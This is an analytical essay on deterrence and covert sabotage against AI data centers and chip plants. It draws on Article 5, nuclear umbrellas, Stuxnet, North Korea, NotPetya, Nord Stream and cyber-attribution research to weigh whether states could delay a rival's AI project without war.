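Article 5 of the NATO treaty does not commit any member to fight. Each member must assist an ally that is attacked, but with "such action as it deems necessary," which need not involve force. When the treaty was drafted in the 1940s, European governments wanted the United States to send troops automatically, and Washington refused. Article 5 also does not mention nuclear weapons. The nuclear umbrella over NATO comes from separate American and British policies.

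NATO has invoked Article 5 only once, after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001. The North Atlantic Council agreed the next day that Article 5 would apply if the attack had come from abroad, and confirmed on October 2, after briefings on the investigation, that it had. The allies then agreed on eight measures, such as sharing intelligence and opening their airspace, and sent radar aircraft to patrol American skies. Confirmation took three weeks even though the attack had killed thousands of people in public. The Council would surely need longer if the cause of a data center failure were disputed, and might never agree.

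### Umbrellas over chip plants and data centers

What a potential attacker has to fear depends partly on where the target stands.

| Location | What Washington has promised | What an attacker might doubt |
|---|---|---|
| American soil | To defend itself, with NATO's help under Article 5 | Whether the damage is great enough to bring a military response |
| NATO members, Japan and South Korea | To help defend them under treaties, with nuclear weapons in reserve | Whether a president would risk American cities for a building abroad |
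| Taiwan | To supply defensive weapons, but not to fight | Whether the United States would fight at all |
| Gulf states | Arrangements that differ by country, all outside NATO's treaty area | Whether Washington would treat the loss as its own |

Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026). Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* predicts that the United States and China will keep most of their data centers at home, where borders give them some protection.

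American allies have much less AI computing power to attack than the United States does. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy found that all the major publicly reported AI data centers in Europe together appeared to contain less computing power than a single cluster in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic. They found no major publicly known AI cluster operating in South Korea, Italy or Australia. For now, the nuclear umbrella over treaty allies matters more for the supply of chips than for data centers. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory those chips need. Like NATO's Article 5, the American treaties with Japan and South Korea let each government decide how to respond to an attack.

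Taiwan has the weakest promise of defense from Washington and perhaps the most valuable targets, since it makes most of the world's advanced chips. The 2018 review extends its nuclear threat to attacks on the infrastructure of "partners" as well as allies. Washington could easily call Taiwan a partner, and the wording would then cover its chip plants even though no treaty protects them. Liang notes that in 2022, before Colby took his present post, he and a co-author recommended planning for the limited use of nuclear weapons against Chinese troops and China's defense industry in a conflict over Taiwan.

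A Chinese missile strike on a Taiwanese chip plant would look like the start of an invasion, and China could not count on the United States to wait to find out whether it was. Quiet sabotage of the plant would not send that signal, and it could slow American AI without touching anything in the United States. That makes chip plants more attractive covert targets than their distance from Silicon Valley suggests.

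### Whether American ownership brings American protection

Data centers in the Gulf present a different problem, because their owners may not be from the host country. In May 2025, President Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build frontier AI data centers. Under the plan announced that month for Stargate UAE, the best-known project, the Emirati company G42 would build the site, and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. An attack on the site would therefore damage an Emirati building and disrupt American companies' operations.

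Article 5 would not apply, because it protects members' territory in the North Atlantic area rather than their companies' property. The 2018 review describes American nuclear commitments to "European, Asian, and Pacific allies" and lists none in the Middle East. Russia's doctrine covers Russian facilities abroad, but only against attacks with nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction. China says it has never provided a nuclear umbrella to anyone, so the owners of a Chinese data center abroad would depend on the host country and any conventional help Beijing chose to send.

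In its 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment, the International Court of Justice considered attacks on ships in the Persian Gulf in the 1980s. One of the damaged ships belonged to an American company but did not fly the American flag, and the court held that an attack on it was not in itself an attack on the United States. Although data centers have no flag, the same reasoning seems to apply to a company's data center abroad, because it is on another country's soil and subject to that country's law.

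A government can still choose to protect assets that it has no duty to defend. In 1987, the United States registered Kuwaiti tankers as American ships so that its navy could escort them. One of them hit a mine on the first escorted voyage. Later that year, after a missile hit another of the tankers, American forces destroyed Iranian oil platforms. Registering the tankers as American made a military response more likely, but it did not prevent attacks.

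The nearest current equivalent for data centers is a single line in the National Security Strategy of November 2025, which says the administration wants a nuclear deterrent and missile defenses to protect Americans, allies and "American assets overseas." The strategy does not define "assets," which might mean only military bases and embassies or might also include a data center full of American-owned chips. The line is too vague for a company to treat as a guarantee, though it might still give an attacker reason for caution.

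### Whether building abroad makes an attack cheaper

The analysis in Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) starts from the drone strikes by which Iran damaged Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in March 2026. Its main concern is how much value a single site can hold, and how quickly losing it could turn into a strategic disadvantage. No agreement with a host state can guarantee that the buildings will survive. (Google's philanthropic arm funds the project, and Google operates data centers in the Gulf.)

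Investors have reached a similar view. Insurance costs in the region are rising, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, and Iran's security chief warned in October 2026 that data centers and undersea cables would be targets if fighting resumed. Iran has explicitly threatened Stargate UAE. The campus was originally planned to cover ten square miles, but that plan is reportedly under review. If the developers scale it back, Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, will have helped shrink an American AI project by attacking other sites and threatening this one.

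China would be a different kind of attacker. To see what changes for it abroad, suppose that in the earlier bombing example, with *s* at 30 percent and *C* at 1,000, bombing a Gulf site would add only 5 percentage points to the chance of war, instead of 20.

| Target | Value of stopping it (*B*) | Added chance of war (*w*) | Expected gain (*sB* − *wC*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training site in the United States | 500 | 20% | −50 |
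| Main training site in the Gulf | 500 | 5% | 100 |
| Gulf site that only serves customers | 100 | 5% | −20 |

The figures are invented, but they show that moving a project abroad can be enough to make the same attack worthwhile. The move matters much less if the most important work stays at home. An attack could also be more likely to succeed abroad, where air defenses may be thinner and spying easier. Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, points out that a Chinese company can rent a neighboring server.

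The 5 percent figure may be too low. China would be attacking the host country as well as the United States, and China buys a lot of oil from the Gulf. American staff might die, and the United States has forces nearby that could respond within hours. These considerations make an open Chinese strike on a Gulf data center unlikely in peacetime. They would do much less to deter covert sabotage, or an attack during a regional war, when many people would assume that Iran was responsible.

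Building data centers in a treaty ally's territory is less risky than building them elsewhere abroad. Bombing a data center in Japan or Norway would be an armed attack on a country that the United States has formally promised to help defend, so the risk of major war would be nearly as great as for an attack on American soil. An attacker would run less risk of war by bombing data centers in countries where that promise is weak or missing.

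### What a government could say or do

Washington could announce that it would treat an attack on certain foreign data centers as an attack on the United States. It came close to this in 2025, when President Trump promised in an executive order to regard an armed attack on Qatar's territory or critical infrastructure as a threat to American peace and security. Such a statement is easy to make, but a later president can revoke an executive order, and a list of protected sites would suggest that an adversary could attack unlisted ones without drawing the same response.

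The administration's other answer is to make nuclear threats more believable. Colby wants limited nuclear options for crises in which the American stakes are "non-existential," according to the Arms Control Association (2026). He argues that political leaders would probably refuse to use nuclear weapons if the only options were catastrophic. Smaller weapons might strengthen the nuclear umbrella over Taiwan or South Korea in a regional war, but they would add very little protection against sabotage.

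Air defenses, reinforced buildings and underground halls would help more, but Brookings warns that they are expensive and might not stop a long series of cheap drone attacks. American troops at the site would make attacking it politically riskier, but they would also make it look more like a military base. Iranian state media justified the attack on Amazon's Bahrain site by claiming that the site supported American military operations.

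The most promising measure is for the United States to keep its most important training runs at home or in allied countries and use data centers in the Gulf to serve customers. An attacker would then have less to gain from striking the Gulf sites. Brookings notes that companies benefit from answering queries close to users, but that location matters far less for training.

That would be hard to sustain if construction at home slowed. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life, and they rank the Emirates beside the United States largely because big projects there move fast. Local opposition to data centers is growing in the United States, and Duncan, Constant and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer to America's Data Center Problem*, look to partnerships abroad. A company that can save a year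 by building in the Gulf has a strong reason to accept some risk of attack, especially if it expects Washington to defend it.

Brookings suggests that a concentration of training clusters abroad could eventually lead the United States to make new commitments to defend them. It compares this possible concentration to the world's dependence on Taiwanese chips. The most dangerous period would come before the United States made those commitments, when the clusters were already valuable but nobody knew whether it would fight for them.

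## What Stuxnet achieved and whether it could be repeated against a nuclear power

Stuxnet is the best-documented case of one state secretly damaging another's strategic technology. It broke machines at a uranium enrichment plant in Iran, and Iran did not go to war over it. This is a useful precedent for sabotaging a rival's AI project without starting a war only if Stuxnet delayed Iran by enough to matter and a country with nuclear weapons would have reacted as mildly.

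### The operation at Natanz

Stuxnet's target was the Fuel Enrichment Plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges spun uranium gas to concentrate the isotope that reactors and bombs need. Iran's main centrifuge, the IR-1, was an obsolete European design that broke often. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, cite a normal failure rate of up to 10 percent a year. Iran built replacements faster than the old machines failed. Because centrifuges broke every week anyway, sabotage could easily be mistaken for ordinary breakdowns.

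In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013), a specialist in industrial control systems, reconstructed the operation from the malware's code and footage of the plant. He found two versions of the malware. Somebody uploaded an early version to a virus-scanning site in 2007, but no antivirus company recognized it. It raised the gas pressure in the centrifuges while the control room saw normal readings. A 2009 version changed the speed of the rotors instead.

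Langner thinks the attackers deliberately limited the damage. They could have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once, but Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily. The attackers instead shortened the machines' lives, so that the failures would look like a result of the plant's own unreliability. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) similarly suggests that the early version could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious.

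The Iranians apparently blamed themselves. The journalist David Sanger said in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2012) that managers fired people and took centrifuges out of service while they looked for the fault. One official told him the purpose was "to make them feel stupid."

The 2009 version was easier to find because it copied itself from computer to computer. VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, detected it in June 2010, and it eventually infected about 100,000 machines worldwide. Sanger, in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, blamed a programming error for its escape from Natanz. Langner considers that technically impossible and thinks contractors carried it from Natanz to their other clients.

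He also argues that the attackers could not call off the operation. Iran blocked their link to the infected computers in August 2010, but the code could run without it. A government that wanted to calm a crisis might be unable to halt its own sabotage.

Neither the United States nor Israel has officially admitted responsibility for Stuxnet. Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012) collects reports from two American newspapers, based on accounts by officials and participants, that the two countries built it together. According to Sanger, the operation, code-named Olympic Games, began under President George W. Bush, and President Obama accelerated it even after the malware became public.

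### How long it delayed Iran

In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, a little over a tenth of those it had installed. Albright and colleagues thought Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation for the replacements but could not rule out bad manufacturing. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted only that foreign software had caused problems in "a limited number" of centrifuges. United Nations cameras recorded workers dismantling the machines, and hundreds of new ones soon arrived, according to a Washington Post report summarized by Daily Alert.

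Meanwhile, the plant's output of low-enriched uranium went up, though the plant might have done better without the attack. Output was still far below what the centrifuges should have produced, and for some months after the losses Iran had to feed in more gas to get the same amount of product.

Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program vary widely. Some early ones ran from three to five years, which the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls exaggerated. The New York Times (2012) reported that the Obama administration's internal estimate was 18 months to two years, but that some experts doubted it. Langner estimates two years. An article on the website of Harvard's Belfer Center puts the delay at "only a year or so." *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) puts it at less than three months.

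Barzashka (2013) goes furthest, arguing in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* that the 2009 version of Stuxnet may have benefited Iran overall. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, she says that Iran became more careful about protecting its nuclear sites and could make progress quietly while the rest of the world thought it had suffered a major setback.

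These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Counting working centrifuges and kilograms of uranium gives a short delay. Longer estimates depend on comparing what Iran did with what it would have done otherwise, which nobody observed. Sanger himself said we will never know whether Iran would have built far better centrifuges without the attack.

Lost materials may also have mattered more than lost time. In a 2011 analysis described by Iran Times, Albright's institute thought Iran might have had the materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1 centrifuges. Iran had deployed 9,000 and probably lost another 1,000 to ordinary breakdowns, which left enough for 2,000 to 5,000 more. Stuxnet used up about 1,000 of those. According to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011), the institute called the attack's effect "significant" in the same analysis but found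 that it had not delayed the buildup of enriched uranium.

The uranium figures are the best hard evidence, and they fit a delay of months better than one of years. The officials who gave the 18-month estimate knew more than outsiders, but some of them seemed eager to take credit.

A more violent attack might not have delayed Iran much longer than Stuxnet did. Langner writes that Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges in the summer of 2010 and had another 5,000 in stock. He thinks that destroying every running machine at once would have set Iran back by no more than the two years he attributes to Stuxnet's slower approach. Pakistan lost about 4,000 centrifuges in an earthquake in 1981 and still built a bomb. AI companies rarely leave thousands of advanced chips in storage, but a large company could move chips from serving customers to a project that had fallen behind.

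### What the operation cost, and how Iran responded

Slayton, a scholar of science and technology at Cornell University, concluded that Stuxnet probably cost the United States and Israel far more than it cost Iran. Intelligence was the greatest expense. Engineers carry much of the knowledge needed to run a plant in their heads, so an attacker needs human spies to get it. Langner adds that the attackers must have tested the malware on working centrifuges filled with uranium gas.

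Slayton estimated that both sides in Stuxnet valued what was at stake about a hundred times more than they spent, so the expense would not have deterred either of them. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to end its independence would care even less about the cost.

In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay concluded that hacking slightly favors strong states, because weapons like Stuxnet are so complicated to build. This contradicts the popular idea that hacking lets weak states threaten strong ones. He also concluded that cyber options are most attractive when deterrence is intact, as the stability-instability paradox would predict.

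Iran seems to have retaliated by hacking. In August 2012, malware wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company. From September, floods of junk traffic repeatedly knocked American banks' websites offline. American officials attributed both campaigns to Iran. Leon Panetta, then the defense secretary, called the retaliation "probably the most destructive attack the private sector has seen to date," which the Cato Institute considers hyperbole.

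Iran had other grievances, though. Western sanctions were hurting its banks and oil exports, and earlier in 2012 someone had wiped computers at its own oil ministry. An article in War on the Rocks recommends skepticism about any claim that a cyber operation did or did not cause blowback, which seems sound advice here.

Iran did not respond to Stuxnet with military force. It was much weaker than the United States, nobody had died, and for most of the operation it did not know it was under attack. China would have more means to retaliate, but it too might spend months looking for faults in its own equipment before suspecting sabotage, and by then any initial anger might have passed.

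Saboteurs had to keep returning to Natanz. An expert quoted in Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* said that a blackout there in April 2021 probably destroyed more centrifuges. Iran blamed Israel and announced within days that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, much closer to weapons grade than before. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed the plant. The sabotage in 2010 had not started a war, but Iran's enrichment program remained a reason for one.

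### Sabotage against North Korea

North Korea is a closer parallel to China or the United States than Iran is in that it has nuclear weapons, which it first tested in 2006. In 2015, Reuters reported that the United States had tried to use a version of Stuxnet against North Korea's nuclear weapons program about five years earlier. The attempt failed because the Americans could not get into the core systems of such an isolated country.

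American hackers reportedly targeted North Korea's missiles next. Sanger and William Broad wrote in 2017 that in 2014 President Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on the country's missile tests. The Musudan, an intermediate-range missile, failed in seven of its eight tests in 2016.

Nobody outside the two governments knows whether the United States caused any of those failures. New missiles often fail, and North Korean engineers may have been unable to master the Musudan's engine, which was adapted from an old Soviet submarine missile. Several of the country's other missiles flew well in the same period. If sabotage delayed the program, the delay was short, since in 2017 North Korea successfully tested missiles with a different engine and enough range to reach the American mainland.

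If the reports are accurate, the United States spent years attacking the weapons that a nuclear power relied on for its survival, and no war followed. This is the best available evidence that nuclear weapons do not protect a country from covert sabotage.

The North Korean case is much weaker evidence about China. North Korea may never have known why a particular missile failed, and a failed test did not affect the rest of its arsenal. In 2016 it also had no proven way to hit the American mainland, so the United States took less risk than it would with China.

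Gartzke and Lindsay warn in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2016) that hacking an enemy's nuclear forces can make war more likely during a crisis. The attacker knows that some of the enemy's weapons may not work but can't reveal this without giving the enemy a chance to repair them. The enemy therefore trusts its weapons and refuses to back down, while the attacker feels safe enough to press on. Sabotaging a purely commercial AI project carries little of this danger.

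### Footholds in infrastructure

Nuclear powers have also hacked into each other's civilian infrastructure. In February 2024, American agencies warned that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, had broken into organizations that run communications, energy, transport and water systems, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The targets made little sense for ordinary spying, and the agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt American infrastructure in a major crisis or a war. China denies this.

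The United States appears to do something similar. Sanger and Nicole Perlroth reported in 2019 that American hackers had placed potentially damaging code inside Russia's power grid.

Nuclear powers break into each other's critical systems in peacetime and can stay there for years, and discovery hasn't led to war. The United States responded to Volt Typhoon with public warnings and a court-approved operation to remove the group's malware from hundreds of routers. Fear of nuclear war would be unlikely to stop a Chinese hacker from entering an American AI company's network.

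There is no public evidence, however, that China has used Volt Typhoon's access to cut off Americans' power or water, or that the United States has used its access in Russia to do similar damage. Each government may fear the response, be saving its access for a war, or have nothing to gain from an attack now. The reported intrusions are therefore consistent with the view that no one will attack.

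Access can also become useless when the target's equipment changes. Langner notes that the early version of Stuxnet depended so closely on the plant's layout that a change in the number of centrifuges would have made it useless, and Iran did later change the number. An intruder who has spent five years in a water company's network may find, when the time comes to attack, that somebody has replaced the equipment. An intruder in an AI data center would have to keep relearning the system, because companies install new chips every year or two.

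### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma*, offers a general explanation for why cyber operations so often disappoint. Lennart Maschmeyer, a researcher at ETH Zürich, compares hackers to undercover agents. Both have to get inside a system that somebody else designed and make it do harm without being noticed. Three qualities determine how effective they are:

- Speed is the time from the start of an operation until it has an effect.
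- Intensity is the severity of the harm to each target, together with the number of targets.
- Control is the attacker's hold over both the system and the consequences.

Improving an operation's speed, intensity or control tends to worsen the other two. An attacker in a hurry has less time to study the target, and so is more likely to make mistakes and be discovered early. Reaching more machines also makes discovery more likely. Avoiding discovery and unintended damage takes more preparation and usually means doing less harm. An operation can do very well on at most two of the three. Stuxnet had intensity and control, but took five years to develop.

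Discovery is especially damaging to hacking operations. A government can continue a secret war after it is exposed, but the victim of a hack can delete the malware and fix the vulnerability that let it in.

Maschmeyer tested his theory on Russian operations against Ukraine, where Russian hackers had unusual advantages. They knew the language, Russian spies had penetrated Ukrainian institutions, and many Ukrainian plants used Russian technology. Even so, he found that the first three major operations had negligible strategic value.

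| Operation | Time from start to finish | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Partial disruption, which Ukraine fixed within 20 hours |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | A blackout, which Ukraine ended within 6 hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | A partial success, which Ukraine reversed in 75 minutes |

In 2017, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malware that spread through Ukrainian accounting software. It did far more damage than the attacks on the power grid, but it also got out of control and crippled companies around the world, including some in Russia. A saboteur who doesn't want to provoke an armed response would have good reason to avoid anything like it.

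AI projects look like poor targets on this theory. If a saboteur took as long to prepare as Stuxnet's creators did, the developer would have replaced the targeted systems before the attack was ready. A saboteur who moved faster would be more likely to make a mistake and alert the victim.

Sabotage subtle enough to escape notice may also be too weak to matter. Large training runs often break down for innocent reasons. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, yet it kept the computers doing useful work more than 90 percent of the time by restarting from saved copies. Sabotage that resembled one of these interruptions would delay the developer by only hours, while a delay of months would prompt an intensive search for the cause.

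Jason Healey, the Columbia scholar who warned about persistent engagement, objects in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022) that Maschmeyer's verdict that cyber operations are of limited use leaves out several key factors. In *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022), Maschmeyer accepts that states can use cyber operations in many situations, but replies that the operations become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. Stopping a rival that is about to build superintelligence would be about as important and urgent as a goal can be, so by his argument cyber operations would be less effective there.

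The trilemma describes what an attacker usually has to give up at a given level of skill. Maschmeyer allows that hackers who are both exceptionally skilled and exceptionally lucky can, in rare cases, escape the tradeoff. Advanced AI could make such skill much more common by doing in days the preparation that used to take months, but it could also help defenders find intruders sooner. A country that fell behind in AI would probably have weaker tools for both attack and defense, a disadvantage that Stuxnet's creators didn't have.

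### What a three-month delay would buy

Suppose a government is eight months behind its rival. The rival expects to reach some decisive level of AI in 12 months, so the government will get there in 20. The government sabotages the rival's project and delays it by three months. The rival now finishes in month 15, still five months ahead.

The government has to succeed three times to get ahead. The victim grows more suspicious after each setback, so suppose its chance of discovering an operation before any damage occurs rises from 10 to 20 to 40 percent. Suppose also that the first discovery ends the campaign.

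| Operation | Chance that the victim discovers it first | Chance that every operation so far succeeds | Lead if they all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 90% | Rival leads by 5 months |
| Second | 20% | 72% | Rival leads by 2 months |
| Third | 40% | 43% | Saboteur leads by 1 month |

The government has a 43 percent chance of overtaking its rival and a 57 percent chance of being discovered. If a war would be ten times as bad for the government as overtaking the rival would be good, the campaign is worthwhile as long as the total risk of war is below about 4.3 percent. This means discovery must have less than about an 8 percent chance of leading to war. That chance depends on whether the victim works out who was responsible and how it responds.

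Time is the tighter constraint. The third operation has to succeed before month 18, when the rival would otherwise finish, so if the government prepares the operations one after another, it has less than six months for each. At seven months each, the third would come three months too late. Of the three Russian operations in the earlier table, only the one against the election commission was quick enough, and Ukraine undid its effects within a day. The government could prepare several operations at once, but then the rival might find them all in a single search.

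The best reply for sabotage draws on Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that a few months could be decisive once AI automates AI research. Suppose AI reaches the decisive level when it automates that research, which then goes ten times as fast. Measured at the old speed, cutting the rival's lead from eight months to five takes away two and a half years of progress but still leaves the rival more than four years ahead.

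Whether the delay changes the outcome depends on how much accelerated research the rival needs before nobody can stop it.

| Accelerated research the rival needs for dominance | With an eight-month lead | With a five-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Rival dominates | Rival dominates |
| 6 months | Rival dominates | Government catches up in time |
| 10 months | Government catches up in time | Government catches up in time |

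The three-month delay matters only in the middle row. Nobody knows which row is realistic, and a desperate government might gamble that the middle one is. It might also value the delay for other reasons, such as extra time to steal the rival's model or to negotiate.

Acceleration can also make sabotage less useful. An attack that keeps the computers idle for three months delays the rival by three months at any stage, but an attack that only ruins work delays the rival by the time it takes to redo that work. Once AI is doing research ten times as fast as humans, the rival could redo three months of human work in about nine days. This second kind of attack would have to come early, when the attacking government would be least sure that it faced a real danger.

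### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The maintenance records from Natanz would do much to settle what Stuxnet did. They would show how many centrifuges failed beyond the usual number, how long the engineers spent looking for the fault, and what expansion the managers postponed. Albright and colleagues could not even confirm that the plant used the equipment targeted by the later version of the malware. The reasoning behind the American estimate of 18 months to two years would also help, if the government declassified it.

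In North Korea's case, historians would need to compare the American record of each operation with the North Korean engineers' explanation of each failed launch. If the two matched, they would confirm that one nuclear power had repeatedly sabotaged another's most important weapons without a war. If the engineers had found an ordinary defect every time, historians would learn very little about either side from the campaign.

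Nothing comparable exists yet for AI. Barnett and Scher say more research is needed on how effective sabotage against AGI projects would be and whether it would prompt escalation. They think rivals can probably see and disrupt one another's projects today, because frontier training requires many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change.

Accidents could provide some of the evidence about how much sabotage would delay an AI developer. Fires, power failures and defective chips already interrupt AI projects, and the companies know how long each interruption lasted and how much it delayed the next model. If losing a whole data center typically delayed a leading developer by a few weeks, covert sabotage would be unlikely to overturn an eight-month lead. If the delay were half a year, a rival would have much more reason to try it. Companies seldom publish these figures,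 but governments could ask for them.

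## Whether the attacker would be identified

Covert sabotage protects the attacker largely because the victim may not know whom to punish. Before publicly blaming a foreign government, the victim must recognize that a failure was an attack, link the attack to a particular group of hackers or agents, link that group to a government, and decide whether to say so.

### From a failure to an accusation

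Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, described attribution as a process in which many specialists gradually reduce uncertainty, rather than a technical puzzle that investigators either solve or fail to solve. Forensic analysts work out how the intruders got in. Other analysts combine those findings with intelligence and political context to explain the operation, and senior officials judge who ordered it and why. The later judgments tend to be less certain, because investigators can learn from log files how malware entered a network but not what a government wanted.

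Sabotage can go uninvestigated if the victim doesn't recognize it. While Stuxnet was disrupting Natanz, for example, the managers there blamed their own staff. Rid and Buchanan write that there are more incidents than investigators can handle, so a breach that seems to have done little harm may get only a brief look. This would help a saboteur who delayed an AI project by a day or two at a time.

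Once investigators know an attack took place, they compare its tools, servers and habits with those of earlier attacks. Some clues, such as the language in the hackers' code, are easy to fake. Others come from carelessness, as when a leader of the hacking collective Anonymous once forgot to turn on the service that hid his internet address and revealed it to the FBI. Rid and Buchanan think attackers reliably make mistakes, although skilled ones take longer to catch.

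Investigators often link a group to a government by considering what the attack required and who stood to gain. Few countries could carry out sabotage that took detailed knowledge of a well-guarded AI project's equipment. Motive is a weaker guide. *Honing Cyber Attribution* warns that motives are so common in cyberspace that reasoning from them can lead to false accusations. China would have an obvious motive to stop an American lab on the verge of superintelligence, but so would Russia, a competing company, or an activist who thought the technology would kill everyone.

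A government that knows who was responsible may hesitate to publish its evidence, because doing so could reveal how its spies work. Rid and Buchanan think more openness would make accusations more credible and let outside experts improve the analysis. They contrast two American examples. In 2012, Leon Panetta described the attack on Saudi Aramco and brought up Iran a few paragraphs later, but offered no evidence linking Iran to the attack. In 2014, the Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking and described the victims and the stolen files in detail.

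Lindsay argued in 2015 that the most harmful attacks are the hardest to keep anonymous. A complicated operation against a valuable target gives the attacker more chances to make a mistake, and the victim is more willing to investigate at length and to retaliate. He used this to explain why anonymous attacks are common against minor targets but rare against major ones. The record partly supports him. Egloff notes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that, contrary to conventional wisdom, investigators have attributed much of the significant activity.

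Lindsay's argument supports the view that fear of war would deter serious covert sabotage as well as bombing. If an attack large enough to delay a leading AI project by months would also prompt an investigation large enough to identify the attacker, a saboteur could not count on staying hidden. But the investigation might take longer than the delay. Rid and Buchanan warn that in a crisis, political events may move faster than analysts can.

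### NotPetya and Nord Stream

The NotPetya malware struck on June 27, 2017. It demanded a ransom, like criminal ransomware, but paying did not recover the victims' files. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days. In January 2018, The Washington Post reported that the CIA had concluded in November 2017, with high confidence, that Russian military intelligence was responsible. The United States and Britain publicly blamed Russia on February 15, 2018, almost eight months after the attack. If the Post's report is right, the United States made its accusation about three months after the CIA reached its conclusion.

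A White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk alone lost up to $300 million. The United States imposed sanctions in March 2018 and indicted six Russian officers in October 2020. Russia denied responsibility. NotPetya supports Lindsay's view that the victims of a very large attack will find out who did it, but it also shows that little urgency may remain by then. The eight-month delay is as long as the rival's entire lead in the previous section's example, so a saboteur could overtake its rival before being accused.

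Investigators with physical evidence do not necessarily identify an attacker faster. On September 26, 2022, explosions in the Baltic Sea wrecked three of the four Nord Stream pipelines, which Russia had built to carry gas to Germany. Investigators soon established that the cause was sabotage. Many people in the West suspected Russia, while Russia blamed Britain and the United States. In 2023, the Washington Post reported that three months before the explosions, a European intelligence service had told the CIA about a Ukrainian plan to attack the pipelines.

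Sweden and Denmark closed their investigations in February 2024 without naming a culprit. German prosecutors pursued several Ukrainian suspects. A Polish court refused to hand one over, and Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said the problem with the newer pipeline was that it was built, not that it was blown up. Italy later handed over another suspect, in November 2025. Ukraine's government denied any involvement.

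Three years after the Nord Stream explosions, no Western government had publicly accused the Ukrainian state. Officials may have lacked proof of who gave the order, but they also had good reason not to press the matter. They were arming Ukraine against Russia, and an accusation would have strained that alliance.

An American president who traced sabotage to China would have different reasons to stay silent. A public accusation would create pressure to retaliate and reveal to investors and allies that an important AI company had been easy to attack. The president might prefer to retaliate in secret. Such silence makes war less likely, but a saboteur can't rely on it, because a leak or a journalist could force the president to respond publicly.

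### Deterrence when the culprit is uncertain

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) showed that better detection can sometimes weaken deterrence.

"Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution" models one defender facing several potential attackers, at most one of which gets an opportunity to attack. The defender then sees a signal that can mislead it into perceiving an attack that never happened, missing a real one, or blaming the wrong attacker.

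After seeing the signal, the defender estimates the probability β that a particular suspect is guilty. The defender gains *y* from retaliating but loses 1 if the suspect is innocent, so its expected gain is *y* − (1 − β). It therefore retaliates if β is greater than 1 − *y*. If *y* is 0.25, the defender must be more than 75 percent sure. Each attacker compares what it would gain from an attack with how much the attack would raise its own chance of facing retaliation.

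When one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others become more aggressive too. Attackers can also encourage the defender to blame someone else. American authorities found that Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses when they attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. Wolitzky told MIT News that if the United States always blamed Russia and China first, North Korea and Iran could attack with impunity.

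Baliga and colleagues give an example in which Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the potential attackers. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of all attacks, but it never mistakes an Israeli attack for a Saudi one. Iran then improves its sensors so that it detects every Israeli attack, but the Israeli attacks it used to miss now look like Saudi ones. The table shows the consequences step by step.

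| Stage | Iran's confidence in Saudi guilt when an attack looks Saudi | Iran's confidence in Israeli guilt when an attack looks Israeli |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new sensors | 100% | 76% |
| With the new sensors, before anyone's behavior changes | 38% | 76% |
| After Saudi Arabia begins attacking at every opportunity | 56% | 62% |
| After Israel does the same | 50% | 67% |

The new sensors first make Iran unsure whether Saudi Arabia is behind the attacks that look Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating for them. Saudi Arabia, which used to attack at half of its opportunities, now attacks at all of them. Some of those attacks look Israeli, so Iran can no longer be sure enough that Israel is behind such attacks to retaliate for them. Israel then stops fearing retaliation too, and Iran deters no attacks even though it detects more of them than before.

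Looking for certainty about who attacked can also lead to more attacks. In another example, the United States learns to recognize a piece of code that only North Korea uses. When an attack seems to come from North Korea but investigators don't find the code, American officials wonder whether it is a false alarm. They become half as likely to retaliate in such cases, and North Korea takes a third of its opportunities to attack instead of a quarter.

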